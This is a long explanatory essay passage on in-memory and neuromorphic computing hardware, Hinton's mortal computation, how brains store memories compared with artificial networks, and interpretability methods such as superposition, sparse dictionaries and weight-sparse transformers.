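In 2023, Manuel Le Gallo and colleagues at IBM described a chip with 64 phase-change grids of 256 by 256 weights. It correctly classified 92.8 per cent of the small pictures in a common test set, close to the same network's accuracy in software. Its best efficiency was 9.76 trillion operations per second per watt. The same year, Stefano Ambrogio and colleagues, also at IBM, ran a speech-recognition network with 45 million weights on more than 140 million phase-change cells across five chips, with accuracy near that of the software version.

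Neither chip could hold a current language model. The 64 grids store about four million weights, so the eight-billion-weight model would need about 1,900 of these chips. Digital hardware has also caught up in energy efficiency, according to its published specifications. NVIDIA's June data sheet lists 17.5 × 10¹⁵ 8-bit operations per second for a Rubin processor. At the 1,800 watts per processor assumed in some of the sheet's comparisons, that is also about 9.7 trillion operations per second per watt. However, the graphics processor gets near that figure only when it uses each fetched weight many times, and IBM made its chip with older 14-nanometre technology.

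*A sub–10-millisecond neural dynamical system based on phase-change memristors* (Cai et al., *Science*, 2026) describes a chip that runs a neural network inside a differential equation. The chip uses phase-change cells, a type of memristor, which is a device whose resistance depends on the current that has passed through it. The network calculates how fast each point on a surface should move. The system then moves the points a short way, estimates the error and adjusts the size of the next step. Instead of suppressing the drift in the cells' conductance, the researchers controlled it and used it to set the steps.

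The chip completed one iteration in 2.12 milliseconds. Compared with other specialised hardware for such systems, it was about 4 to 36 times as fast and used about a twelfth to a twenty-fifth of the power. Across the whole task it was 50 to 478 times as fast as NVIDIA's A100, a graphics processor from 2020. Peking University's *PKU-led research team develops world's first chip matching speed of human brain* (2026) gives the 478-fold figure for reconstructing the folded surface of the brain's cortex. The figure combines hardware measurements with simulations, and it does not apply to language models, which have far more weights and must also compute attention. The experiment did not compare the chip's speed with a brain's, despite the headline.

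Other recent work deals with the defects one at a time. The University of Hong Kong's *HKU-ECE Research Team Overcomes Major Challenges in Memristive Associative Memory* (2026) describes a learning method that adapts to the faulty cells in a particular crossbar. University of Michigan Engineering's *memristor demonstrates use in fully analog hardware based neural network* (2026) describes a device that keeps intermediate conductances for a long time. A small analog network using the device controlled a balancing lever.

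### Spiking chips

People use the word "neuromorphic" both for crossbars, which do the multiplication in memory, and for spiking chips, which change how units communicate. In a spiking network, a unit adds up incoming pulses and sends out a pulse when the total passes a threshold. Units that receive nothing do little work, so the chip saves energy when most of them are silent. IBM's TrueNorth of 2014 used spikes and kept digital memory beside its units. Its successor, NorthPole, also keeps memory beside the arithmetic but doesn't use spikes, and a graphics processor can simulate a spiking network while keeping the weights in external memory.

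R. Colin Johnson predicted in Communications of the ACM that the von Neumann architecture's dominance would begin to fade by 2020, using TrueNorth as his main example. He also named an obstacle, which was that programmers, languages and tools all assumed the old design. Specialised processors did spread, as he expected, but most of the successful ones kept a separate memory and reused the data from each fetch more. Transformers don't communicate by spikes, so developers would have to convert or retrain them to run on a chip like TrueNorth.

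### Weights as plain data

A digital memory stores each weight as a pattern of bits, so a copy is exact and a program can check it bit by bit. Sending the example model's 16 gigabytes over a connection of 100 gigabits per second takes little more than a second. A company can train a model once and run it on thousands of machines, and anyone who obtains a copy, with or without permission, can copy and run it too.

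Training large models also depends on exact copies. Many processors hold the same weights, calculate gradients on different parts of the text, and average the gradients. Each processor then makes the same change to its weights, so every copy learns from all the text. Developers also save the weights at intervals so they can return to the last saved version if a machine fails or the training goes wrong. A researcher who damages a model by editing it can reload the original.

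Experiments on trained networks use the same freedom. In causal tracing, Meng and colleagues could attribute a change in the output to a single restored vector because everything else stayed the same. On an analog chip, they would have had to repeat each run to separate the vector's effect from fluctuations in the chip. They would also have had to measure the conductances to find out the network's actual weights.

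### Hinton's mortal computation

In *The Forward-Forward Algorithm* (2022), Geoffrey Hinton proposed giving up the ability to copy a network exactly. He argued that conventional computers have to follow instructions exactly because programmers once had no other way to make them do a particular task. A network that learns can instead adapt to its hardware. Manufacturers could then make cheap, low-power analog devices that differ in unknown ways, and each would learn weights suited to it. Those weights would be useless in any other device, so the knowledge would be lost with the hardware. Hinton called this mortal computation and suggested that it may be the only way to run a network with a trillion weights on a few watts.

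Such a device couldn't easily learn by the usual method, which needs an exact description of every layer in order to work backwards from the error. Hinton's replacement runs the network forwards twice, once on real data and once on false data, such as a picture with the wrong label. Each layer has its own aim, which is to make the quantity

p = σ(y₁² + y₂² + … − θ)

high for real data and low for false data, where the y's are the layer's activations, θ is a threshold, and σ maps any number to between 0 and 1. The change to a weight depends on the activations at its two ends and on one number for the whole layer, and no error signal has to travel back through other layers. *The Predictive Forward-Forward Algorithm* (2023) develops the method further and sees it as promising for analog hardware, although its own version needs three forward passes per step instead of two.

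Hinton tested the forward-forward algorithm mainly on small images, where it performed nearly as well as backpropagation but learned somewhat more slowly. He didn't expect it to replace backpropagation where power is plentiful, and nobody has shown that it can train a large language model.

The amount of computation needed for training is a more serious objection. Training takes roughly six operations per weight for every token, so training an eight-billion-weight model on 15 trillion tokens takes about as many operations as generating 45 trillion tokens. A device producing 100 tokens per second without a break would need some 14,000 years to generate that many. If each device had to learn separately from so much text, its training would use far more energy than it could ever save by answering questions efficiently. Mortal computation would therefore need devices that learn from much less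 data, as people do, or an efficient way to pass on what one device has learned.

Hinton's answer was distillation, in which a new network learns to imitate the outputs of an old one. This transfers what the network does without copying its weights, but it is slow and inexact. A sentence of 20 tokens from a vocabulary of 128,000 contains at most 340 bits. The old network's full list of probabilities for each token contains more, but still far less than identical digital models can share by exchanging gradients. Two such models with eight billion weights, at two bytes per gradient, share 128 billion bits at once. In talks in 2023, Hinton presented this difference as a great advantage of digital models over brains.

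Computing inside memory doesn't require mortality in Hinton's sense. The IBM teams trained their networks in software and then wrote the weights into phase-change cells, correcting each cell until its conductance was close to the target. They could write the same weights into another chip if the first one failed. The weights on the two chips would match only approximately, and the exact weights would remain in ordinary digital memory.

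## How do brains store memories, and how do artificial networks differ?

Von Neumann modelled the circuits of his 1945 computer on nerve cells. A decade later, he compared the brain to a computer in *The Computer and the Brain*, which he wrote for a series of lectures at Yale in 1956. He was too ill to give them, according to MacTutor's *Von Neumann Silliman lectures*, and the unfinished manuscript was published in 1958, after his death.

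Von Neumann estimated that a nerve cell needed about 15 milliseconds to recover after firing, at least 10,000 times as long as a transistor. But it took up less than a hundred-millionth of the space and used correspondingly little energy. He concluded that a large brain should do many things at once, while a large computer should do most things one after another.

Von Neumann thought the brain must have a large memory, since every computer needed one, but he admitted that nobody knew where it was. Nerve cells might fire more easily after frequent use, or the connections between them might change. Genes or other self-perpetuating chemicals might store information, and so might loops of cells that keep one another active. He doubted that such loops were the main store, because experience with computers had shown how expensive it is to build a memory out of active parts such as vacuum tubes.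 The ENIAC had 22,000 tubes but could hold only a few dozen ten-digit numbers in its main memory. Later computers used cheaper components for memory than for arithmetic, and he thought the brain might do the same.

He also estimated the memory's size. If 10¹⁰ nerve cells each take in 14 bits per second for 60 years, and the brain never truly forgets anything, it has to hold 2.8 × 10²⁰ bits. This is far too high because it treats every cell as a separate sense organ. *Key-value memory in the brain* (Gershman, Fiete and Irie, 2025) cites later estimates ranging from 10⁷ to 10¹⁵ bits, so the figure is still very uncertain.

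### Changing the connections

Most neuroscientists now think the brain stores memories by changing the connections between nerve cells, or neurons. A neuron sends electrical pulses, called spikes, along a fibre called an axon. Where the axon meets another neuron, at a synapse, a spike can release chemicals that make the other neuron more or less likely to fire. In 1949 the psychologist Donald Hebb proposed that a synapse grows stronger when the first neuron repeatedly helps to make the second one fire. In the simplest mathematical version, the change in strength is the product of the two neurons' activity. The linear associator stores information using this rule, although Gershman and colleagues note that learning in the brain is more complicated.

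Tim Bliss and Terje Lømo found an effect of this kind in 1973. They stimulated a pathway into the hippocampus of anaesthetised rabbits with short, rapid bursts of pulses, and the pathway's synapses stayed stronger for hours. Neuroscientists call this long-term potentiation. Synapses can also weaken for a long time, for example when the activity of the two neurons they connect is poorly matched. This is called long-term depression.

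Both effects occur under artificial stimulation, so they don't by themselves show that synapses store memories. Studies of learning in animals provide better evidence. *Reductionism in Engram Neuroscience* (Mace, O'Sullivan and Wilson, 2026) cites experiments in which learning to fear a signal strengthened synapses in the amygdala, a region involved in fear. In fruit flies, researchers have traced how an experience changes particular synapses and how those changes alter the fly's later behaviour. Mace and colleagues accept that synaptic change causes learned behaviour but consider it unproven that memories are stored only in synaptic strengths.

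The psychologist Karl Lashley looked for the location of memories in the brain by training rats to run mazes and cutting out pieces of their cortex, the brain's outer layer. On difficult mazes, the number of errors depended mainly on how much cortex he had removed, and much less on which part. In 1950, after three decades of such work, he reported that he had not found the engram, the physical trace of a memory.

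Lashley's result resembles the gradual weakening of memories in a damaged linear associator. But a rat can find its way by sight, smell, touch and the feel of its own movements. If each sense had its own memory in a different part of the cortex, larger wounds would also impair the rat's navigation more, wherever they were. The experiments therefore ruled out a single small store in the cortex, but they could not show that every memory is spread over all of it.

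### Switching on a memory with light

Xu Liu, Steve Ramirez and colleagues, in Susumu Tonegawa's laboratory at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, took a more precise approach in 2012. They altered mice so that neurons in one part of the hippocampus, the dentate gyrus, would make a light-sensitive protein when they became active. Blue light could then make those neurons fire. A drug in the food blocked this labelling, so the researchers could choose when it happened:

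1. They withdrew the drug, put the mice in a new chamber and gave them mild shocks to the feet. Neurons that were active during this experience made the protein.
2. They gave the drug again to prevent further labelling.
3. They put the mice in a different chamber, where they had never had a shock, and shone light into the dentate gyrus through an optical fibre.

The mice froze, a sign of fear, when the light was on, but mice whose neurons had been labelled in a chamber without shocks did not. Activating a small group of neurons was therefore enough to bring back a fear. In terms of the linear associator, the researchers had artificially switched on part of a key and observed the value it retrieved. This doesn't show which physical change links the key to the value.

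In 2015 Tomás Ryan and colleagues, in the same laboratory, tested whether that change was the strengthening of synapses. Immediately after the shocks, they injected mice with anisomycin, which stops cells from making the new proteins that lasting potentiation needs. The mice later showed little fear in the chamber where they had been shocked. *Synaptic Ensemble Underlying the Selection and Consolidation of Neuronal Circuits during Learning* points out that such a result ordinarily can't distinguish a memory that was never stored from one the animal can't retrieve. Ryan and colleagues could tell the two apart because they had labelled the neurons active during the shocks. When they activated these neurons with light, the mice froze.

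Labelled neurons in the dentate gyrus also had more connections to labelled neurons in the next region, CA3, than to unlabelled ones, even though the drug had prevented the usual strengthening of synapses. According to *What is memory?*, this suggests that the memory is stored in the pattern of connections between neurons, and that stronger synapses are needed to retrieve it rather than to store it.

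This experiment is a problem for the claim that only the strengths of existing synapses matter. Some critics of the synaptic account treat it as evidence that memories are not in synapses at all, but the pattern of connections also consists of synapses. In an artificial network, the weight matrix records both which units are connected and how strongly, because a missing connection is a weight of zero.

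### The case for a memory that can be read and written

The psychologist Randy Gallistel and the computer scientist Adam Philip King made a more fundamental objection in their book *Memory and the Computational Brain* (2009). *Cellular computation and cognition* summarises Gallistel's view that animals remember facts about the world, such as distances, amounts and locations, and that associations between events can't capture these facts, least of all numbers.

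One of Gallistel and King's examples is the desert ant, which wanders in search of food and then runs almost straight back to its nest. To do this, the ant needs a running total of its movements. If it is 10 metres east and 4 metres north of the nest and walks 3 metres west, the total must become 7 east and 4 north. They argue that this requires a memory that the brain can write to, read from and use in arithmetic, like the memory of a von Neumann computer.

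They think the strength of a synapse is a poor place to store a number such as the time between two events, because it may also depend on how often the events occurred together. If ten experiences with a short interval and thirty with a longer one produce the same strength, nothing can later recover the interval from it. They suggest that molecules inside neurons could hold numbers more compactly and accessibly.

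The objection seems too strong as a claim about what connections can do in principle. The linear associator stored numbers after one exposure and could return them exactly, although no single weight contained them. A brain can also hold a quantity briefly in its activity. In fruit flies, neurons arranged in a ring maintain a local peak of activity that moves around the ring as the fly turns. Gallistel and King's better argument is therefore empirical. They may be right that brains store some lasting quantities inside cells, even if a network could store them another way.

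### A duration inside one neuron

The best-known evidence for this view comes from experiments on blinking. If a tone always precedes a puff of air to the eye by 300 milliseconds, an animal learns to blink just before the puff. The blink depends on Purkinje cells, large neurons in the cerebellum that normally fire 40 to 80 times per second and hold back the neurons that close the eye. With training, these cells learn to pause their firing at the right moment.

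The usual explanation is that the timing comes from activity in the network. *Perceiving the passage of time* describes one such proposal, in which a signal sets off changing activity in a large population of small neurons called granule cells. Different granule cells are active at different moments, so a Purkinje cell can learn when to pause by changing the strength of its synapses with the ones active at the right time.

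Johansson, Jirenhed and colleagues (2014), in *Memory trace and timing mechanism localized to cerebellar Purkinje cells*, bypassed the granule cells in ferrets whose forebrains they had removed under anaesthesia. Instead of playing a tone, they sent regular electrical pulses, usually 100 per second, directly into the granule cells' axons. After a fixed interval they stimulated the climbing fibre, the input that normally signals the puff of air. The pulses were all alike, so the Purkinje cell received no pattern that could indicate how much time had passed.

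Johansson (2015), in *A Purkinje cell Timing Mechanism*, reports recordings from 23 cells trained with intervals of 150, 200 or 300 milliseconds. The cells paused firing at times that matched the interval. After training, pulses as short as 17.5 milliseconds or as long as 800 still produced a pause with the learned timing. Drugs that blocked inhibition from neighbouring neurons left the pause almost unchanged. One cell that had learned a 200-millisecond interval was then trained with a 350-millisecond one, and developed a second pause near the end of the new interval.

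In *Quantitative properties of the creation and activation of a cell-intrinsic duration-encoding engram* (2022), Gallistel, Johansson and colleagues examined the pauses one at a time instead of averaging them. A single volley of incoming spikes was enough to trigger a pause, and later ones didn't affect its timing. The pause's beginning and end varied almost independently from one trial to the next. The researchers infer that the cell reads the stored duration twice, once for the beginning and once for the end.

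These experiments are good evidence that a Purkinje cell can learn a duration without a time signal from other neurons, but the learning could still happen at the cell's synapses. In *A biochemical mechanism for time-encoding memory formation within individual synapses*, Mandwal, Orlandi and colleagues (2021) propose a model in which the timing depends on the chemistry of individual synapses. Johansson suggests instead that the cell chooses among regulatory proteins that act after different delays. When Gallistel and colleagues published their analysis, they were still looking for the molecular structure that encodes the interval. Much of the evidence also comes from one laboratory, at Lund University.

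Even if the cell stores the duration, that falls well short of the memory Gallistel and King describe. The cell uses its stored duration to time one response. No experiment has shown another part of the brain retrieving the 300 milliseconds and adding to it, as an ant would have to do with a stored distance.

### The dispute today

Trettenbrein (2016), in *The Demise of the Synapse As the Locus of Memory*, took the work of Ryan and Johansson as early biological support for Gallistel and King. He also cited an experiment on neurons from the sea slug *Aplysia*, in which a lasting memory returned after researchers had erased its effects on synapses and behaviour. Langille and Brown (2018), in *The Synaptic Theory of Memory*, replied to his criticisms one by one. In their view, activity at a synapse starts a chain of chemical events inside the cell that leads to memories in networks of neurons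 with altered synapses. On this view, the synaptic theory predicts that molecules inside a cell matter.

Other evidence more directly supports the view that synapses store memories. *A Synaptic Framework for the Persistence of Memory Engrams* describes a technique that colours a synapse differently depending on whether the neurons on each side were active during learning. After fear conditioning, synapses between two active neurons in the hippocampus were larger and more densely packed. In mice with a version of Alzheimer's disease, researchers repaired memory by using light to strengthen the synapses of labelled neurons.

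Some findings suggest that molecules may also store memories. Mace and colleagues list simple memories that survived an insect's metamorphosis or the regrowth of a flatworm's head. In sea slugs and worms, researchers seem to have transferred a memory from one animal to another, possibly through RNA. So far this has worked only for simple memories, such as heightened sensitivity, and nobody has shown in detail how a molecule would store a complex one.

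A 2025 study of mouse hippocampus by Marco Uytiepo and colleagues complicates Hebb's account. They labelled neurons that had been active during learning and reconstructed their connections with electron microscopes. The neurons' structure had changed, and more of their axon endings made contact with several neurons at once. But the labelled neurons were no more likely to connect with each other than with other neurons.

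Mace and colleagues suspect that evolution produced several ways of storing information. A single memory could depend on fast chemical changes at first and on altered structure later. This is plausible, but for memories as detailed as a route or a conversation, the evidence for storage in connections between neurons is still much stronger than the evidence for storage in molecules.

### How much a synapse can hold

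The capacity of a synapse depends on how many different strengths it can have. *Nanoconnectomic upper bound on the variability of synaptic plasticity* (Bartol, Bromer and colleagues, 2015) estimated this number from the sizes of synapses in rats. The team reconstructed a 6 by 6 by 5 micrometre block of hippocampus containing 449 synapses. Most of them sat on spines, small bumps on the receiving neuron, and a larger spine head generally means a stronger synapse.

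Sometimes one axon makes two synapses on the same branch of the same neuron. Both synapses have experienced the same activity on both sides, so any difference in their sizes shows how precisely the brain sets synapse size. Bartol and colleagues had only 17 such pairs, including seven from two other animals. The two spine heads in a pair were nearly identical, with a typical variation of 8.3 per cent, while spine heads overall differed up to 60-fold in volume. About 26 distinguishable sizes fit in this range, each about 17 per cent larger than the last. Since log₂ 26 is 4.7, they concluded that a synapse can store 4.7 bits.

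The figure depends on the method and the part of the brain. Members of the same group found 2.7 bits in the dentate gyrus in 2018, and 3.7 after long-term potentiation. In 2024 they revised the original figure to between 4.1 and 4.6 bits, using a method that accounts for how often each synapse size occurs. *Binary and analog variation of synapses between cortical pyramidal neurons* reports a different pattern in the visual cortex of mice. When two synapses connected the same two neurons, both were usually in the same state, large or small, but the remaining variation in their sizes was unrelated. If only the shared state reflects the neurons' past activity, each synapse stores at most one bit.

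None of these figures can be compared directly with the 3.6 bits per parameter that Morris and colleagues measured in language models, because nobody has made the equivalent measurement in a brain. The 4.7 bits come from counting possible states. *Structural Synaptic Plasticity Has High Memory Capacity and Can Explain Graded Amnesia* explains that such a count gives an upper limit, which an observer could reach by inspecting every synapse, whereas a network has to retrieve its information through the activity of neurons. The matching figure for a weight stored as a 16-bit number is 16 bits, of which Morris and colleagues could recover only 3.6 from the models' predictions.

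Synapses are also unreliable, because many spikes release no chemicals at all. If each spike succeeds with probability p, the number of spikes that a synapse has to average over to reach a precision of 8.3 per cent is

n = (1 − p) / (p × 0.083²)

With p = 0.1, this comes to about 1,300 spikes, or 22 minutes at one spike per second. A computer can set a weight to an exact value in one step.

### Learning fast and learning slowly

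The network that forgot how to add ones while learning to add twos kept everything in one set of weights. In 1995 James McClelland, Bruce McNaughton and Randall O'Reilly proposed that mammals avoid this kind of forgetting by having two learning systems. In their theory, called complementary learning systems, the hippocampus quickly stores individual events, and the neocortex, the large outer part of the brain, slowly learns what many events have in common.

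The theory fits the case of Henry Molaison. In 1953, a surgeon removed much of his hippocampus on both sides to treat his epilepsy. He could no longer form lasting memories of events, but he remembered much of his earlier life. The rest of his brain evidently held enough of those memories for him to recall them without the missing tissue.

The systems suit different tasks because their patterns overlap to different degrees. Suppose that 20 out of 1,000 neurons, chosen at random, are active for each memory. Two memories then share 0.4 neurons on average, so storing one hardly disturbs the other. The hippocampus uses sparse patterns like these. If 200 neurons are active for each memory, two memories share 40 on average. But sparse patterns make it harder to generalise, as French found, so the brain also needs a system whose patterns overlap.

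The hippocampus can help the cortex learn by replaying recent events during rest and sleep. McClelland and colleagues showed why this would help, using a network trained on facts about animals and plants. When they then trained it on penguins alone, it soon lost much of what it had learned about other animals, because a bird that swims and doesn't fly conflicted with the earlier examples. When they mixed penguins with those examples, the network learned about penguins more slowly but kept what it had learned before. Developers of language models get a similar benefit by shuffling the training text.

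There is good evidence that replay occurs and that it helps learning. In 1994 Matthew Wilson and Bruce McNaughton reported that neurons in a rat's hippocampus that fired together while it explored tended to fire together again during sleep afterward. Gabrielle Girardeau and colleagues later used electrical stimulation to disrupt the bursts of activity during which replay occurs. Their rats learned a maze more slowly than rats that received the same stimulation at other times.

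But the cortex can sometimes learn quickly. In 2007 Dorothy Tse and colleagues trained rats for weeks to associate flavours with places in an arena. The rats could then learn new pairs in a single trial, and two days later they no longer needed the hippocampus to remember them. McRae and Hetherington found something similar in artificial networks, where new items interfered little with old ones if they fitted what the network had already learned.

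### Finding a memory and holding its content

Gershman and colleagues describe the division between hippocampus and cortex in the terms engineers use for attention. On their account, the hippocampus and the areas around it store keys, used only to find memories, and the neocortex stores values, the contents of those memories. They compare this to a book, whose index lists where to find a subject but doesn't explain it. Timothy Teyler and Pascal DiScenna had already described the hippocampus as an index in the 1980s.

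Separating keys from values is useful because they have different requirements. Keys should differ from one another as much as possible, so that a cue retrieves one memory and not similar ones. Values should represent the contents of memories faithfully, including what different memories have in common. A Hopfield network can't meet both requirements because each pattern is both key and value.

Gershman and colleagues support this account with three kinds of evidence:

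- People seem to forget mainly because they can't find a memory. In experiments by Richard Shiffrin, people saw several lists of words and had to recall the list before the latest one. Their success depended on the length of the list they were recalling and not on the length of the later one, which it should have done if new words had pushed out old ones. In another study, people remembered the positions of fewer words as time passed, but the positions they did remember were as exact as before.
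- The hippocampus seems to select which memory comes back. Rats that had received shocks in one chamber froze only in that chamber a day later, but after a week they also froze in a different one. A short visit to the first chamber restored the distinction, except in rats with damage to the hippocampus.
- People can often tell that they know an answer before they can produce it. This would make sense if their brains had matched a key but not yet retrieved its value.

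The evidence fits the account but doesn't rule out others. Gershman and colleagues' claim that memories are stored indelibly goes well beyond that evidence. An experiment can show that a seemingly lost memory has come back, but not that every memory that stays lost is still stored.

They also point out that any linear layer trained by gradient descent can be rewritten as a key-value memory. If xₙ is the input at training step n and eₙ is the error signal multiplied by the step size, both written as rows, the final weights are

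W = W₀ + x₁ᵀe₁ + x₂ᵀe₂ + x₃ᵀe₃ + …

The inputs act as keys and the errors as values, and Gershman and colleagues say that such a layer never forgets. But the layer keeps only the sum, and the separate terms generally can't be recovered from it, as in the linear associator. The rewriting also applies to so many networks that we learn little from it about brains in particular. The claim about the hippocampus and the neocortex is more informative, because experiments could prove it wrong.

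A von Neumann computer separates memory from processing. If the claim is right, brains instead separate finding a memory from holding its content, and the neurons that do either job also process information. The brain finds a key by its resemblance to a cue, so it doesn't need an exact address. Gershman and colleagues acknowledge that how neurons would do this is still an open question.

### Learning from local signals

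Artificial networks mostly learn by backpropagation, which works backwards from the error at the output. Suppose that a unit in the middle of a network feeds two others, through weights of 0.5 and −2, and that the error signals at those two are 0.1 and 0.3. The unit's own error signal, leaving aside the slope of its function f, is

0.5 × 0.1 + (−2) × 0.3 = −0.55

A weight leading into the unit changes in proportion to this number. The number would have no obvious way to reach a synapse in the same position, because axons carry spikes in one direction and the strengths 0.5 and −2 belong to synapses further on.

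A synapse does have access to the activity on both sides of it and to chemicals such as dopamine, which the brain releases over wide areas. Many models of learning in brains therefore use rules of the form

change in strength = step size × activity before × activity after × chemical signal

A single broadcast signal can carry information to all the synapses about whether an outcome was better or worse than expected, but not about which synapses were responsible. Learning from this signal alone tends to be slow in large networks. Some neurons receive more specific signals. For example, each Purkinje cell has its own climbing fibre, which signalled when the pause should come in Johansson's experiments.

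Brains may also approximate backpropagation. In 2016 Timothy Lillicrap and colleagues sent errors backwards through fixed random weights instead of the network's forward weights. The network still learned, because its forward weights gradually aligned with the random ones. The method worked well on small tasks but much less well on large sets of photographs. Researchers have since proposed several other schemes, and nobody has established which, if any, the brain uses.

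### Learning all the time, in a brain that keeps changing

A brain can store something new at any moment, without a separate training phase, and recalling a memory can alter it. In 2000 Karim Nader and colleagues reminded rats of a fear they had learned and then injected anisomycin into the amygdala. The rats lost the fear, whereas the same injection without the reminder had no such effect. A language model's weights, by contrast, do not change when it answers a question.

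Brains also form and lose synapses. In rodents, up to 15 per cent of spines in the sensory cortex and 5 per cent in the motor cortex are replaced each day, according to *Hebbian Wiring Plasticity Generates Efficient Network Structures for Robust Inference*. If every spine had a 5 per cent chance of disappearing each day, only about a fifth would last a month. But many last for months, so most of the turnover must occur in a less stable group.

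The neural activity that represents a familiar thing can change too, a process neuroscientists call representational drift. Yaniv Ziv and colleagues recorded hundreds of neurons in the hippocampus of mice as the mice ran along the same track over 45 days. Any two days shared only 15 to 25 per cent of the active position-coding neurons, but these were enough to work out where the mouse was.

In *Challenging the Intuition about Memory and Computation in Theories of Cognition*, Kerdels and Peters think such changes make it misleading to picture the brain's memory as a container. If the brain stored a pattern of activity and then changed how it encodes things, the rest of the brain could no longer read the pattern. They suggest that remembering instead restores the network, or part of it, to an earlier state of activity. They offer this as a position, not an experimental finding. The neurons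 that read a pattern might also adjust as it drifts, and so still be able to read it.

Language models avoid the problem because developers freeze their weights. It could still arise in a design like Co-LMLM, whose external store uses the model's own vectors as keys. If developers trained the model further without rebuilding the store, the model's new queries might not match the old keys.

### Spikes instead of numbers

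A unit in a standard artificial network outputs a number, such as 1.1, while a neuron sends spikes of nearly equal size and conveys information through how many it sends and when. Researchers often treat a unit's activation as a neuron's average firing rate, but this leaves out the timing. Gallistel and colleagues found that the learned response of a trained Purkinje cell is a single unusually long gap between two spikes. Averaging over a second or more would hide most of this gap.

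One neuron may also perform a computation that requires many artificial units. In 2021, David Beniaguev and colleagues trained artificial networks to predict the spikes of a detailed computer model of a neuron from the cortex, and needed five to eight layers to do it accurately. Von Neumann had earlier noted that a neuron's response might depend on which combination of its synapses was active. A fair comparison with a computer would then count synapses instead of neurons, and he thought this could make the brain's number of working parts 10 to 100 times larger.

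## What does knowledge in weights mean for understanding a network?

Neuroscientists can't yet measure the strength of every synapse in a brain, but anyone with a copy of a language model can read all its weights exactly, change any of them and run the model again. The model's file gives each weight's layer, row and column, but not what the weight contributes.

That contribution also depends on other weights. The unit in the earlier example has weights of 0.8, −0.4 and 0.3 and a bias of −0.1. If an engineer doubles all four numbers and halves every weight leading out of the unit, the network's outputs stay the same. A weight of 0.8 in one network can therefore have the same effect as a weight of 1.6 in another. If the weights leading out of the unit are all zero, the 0.8 has no effect.

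Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, measured how often a person could describe when a single weight matters. They sampled weights from feed-forward layers and did the following for each one:

1. Set the weight to zero and record where the model's predictions change most.
2. Give those passages to another language model, which writes 100 short programs. Each is a guess at when the weight matters, such as "the previous token is a quotation mark".
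3. Put the weight back only where a program's condition holds. This should repair at least three quarters of the damage. Putting it back only where the condition doesn't hold should repair at most a quarter.
4. Keep the best program and test it on ten fresh samples of text.

In Pythia-70m, an ordinary language model with 70 million parameters, 0.4 per cent of the sampled weights passed reliably, compared with 1.5 per cent in a small ordinary model trained on simple stories. Some of the other weights may have a describable role that a short program can't capture, because the programs mostly tested for particular nearby tokens. Even so, understanding an ordinary network one weight at a time looks hopeless.

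### Three features in two units

A leading explanation is superposition, which means that a layer represents more features than it has units by using directions that overlap. A feature here is a property of the input, such as being in French. Suppose a layer has only two units and represents three features by these directions:

French = (1, 0)

chemistry = (−0.5, 0.87)

poetry = (−0.5, −0.87)

Each direction has length 1, and any two have a dot product of about −0.5. For a French text with neither of the other features, the activations are 1 and 0. The next layer can test for each feature by taking the dot product of the activations with that feature's direction, which gives 1, −0.5 and −0.5. The function f turns the negative numbers into zero, so only the result for French stays above zero.

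For a French text about chemistry, the activations are the sum of two directions, (0.5, 0.87). The tests give 0.5, 0.5 and −1, so the next layer detects both features but at half strength. For a French poem about chemistry, the three directions cancel out and the layer detects nothing. This matters little if the features are rare. If each occurs independently in 5 per cent of texts, only 0.7 per cent of texts contain two or more. If each occurs in half of all texts, half of them contain two or more.

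Neither unit represents a single feature. The first unit's activation depends on all three features, and a weight of −0.5 leading out of it could belong to the test for chemistry or for poetry. This is the same kind of interference as in the linear associator, but here it occurs between features in the activations.

Researchers had suspected for some time that networks can represent more features than they have units. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) first demonstrated it clearly in *Toy Models of Superposition*. They trained tiny networks to compress five features of unequal importance into two units and then reconstruct them. When the features were usually present, the network represented the two most important ones as directions at right angles and dropped the other three. When each feature was absent 80 per cent of the time, the network kept four, arranged in two pairs, with the features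 in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90 per cent, it kept all five, arranged as a pentagon.

Elhage and colleagues were unsure how much of this applies to real networks, which have far more units and no list of true features to check against. *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (2025) extends the experiment to artificial data with 1,000 features. More frequent features were better represented. The researchers could also change the amount of superposition by adjusting weight decay, a training rule that pulls weights towards zero, so the number of units alone does not determine it.

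### Dictionaries and graphs of activations

If features are overlapping directions, researchers can try to recover the directions from the activations. A sparse autoencoder, or sparse dictionary, is a second network that they train to rewrite each activation vector x as a sum

x ≈ z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + zₘdₘ

where the d's are learned directions and m is usually much larger than the number of entries in x. Training reduces the error of the sum while keeping nearly all the z's at zero. In the example above, a successful dictionary would contain the three directions and describe (1, 0) as "French". In a real model, people or other language models have to name each direction by looking at the texts that activate it.

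The descriptions leave a lot out. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier test in which researchers replaced the activations at one layer of GPT-4 with their reconstruction from a dictionary of 16 million features. GPT-4 then predicted text only as well as a model trained with about a tenth of the computation.

Transcoders apply the idea to a calculation instead of a vector, using sparse features to predict a feed-forward layer's output from its input. Researchers can then trace how features in one layer influence those in the next. An attribution graph shows these influences for one prompt. In 2025 Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic published one for a prompt asking for the capital of the state containing Dallas. One path led from "Dallas" through features for Texas to "Austin". When the researchers replaced the Texas features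 with those for California, the model answered "Sacramento".

These graphs have the great advantage of working on large commercial models. But according to Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, they don't fully explain why attention selects one position over another. The general connections between features are also too noisy to read, so researchers have to calculate a new graph for each prompt. A graph of the Dallas prompt therefore doesn't show how the same weights behave on a different one.

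A transcoder can also give the right answer using different steps from the model's. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits*, a 2026 conference paper, tests this on a toy network with a known mechanism. Cross-layer transcoders, whose features can write directly to several later layers, replaced multi-step calculations with sums of one-step calculations. In the Dallas example, this kind of error would connect "Dallas" directly to "Austin" and leave out Texas.

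Separate dictionaries may not always be necessary. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues report that the units of feed-forward layers give descriptions as sparse as those from autoencoders, and they trace circuits using the units alone. Earlier work found the layers' own keys and values nearly as interpretable as dictionary features. But a short list of active units can still be hard to understand if each unit responds to several unrelated things.

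### Networks with few connections

Gao and colleagues at OpenAI trained transformers with few connections, so that there would be less to untangle than in an ordinary network. After every training step, they kept only the largest weights in each matrix and set the rest to zero, leaving about one in 1,000 in the sparsest models. They trained the models on Python code. For each of 20 simple tasks, they then searched for the smallest part of the model, or circuit, that could still do the task with everything else frozen at its average activation. At equal accuracy, these circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models.

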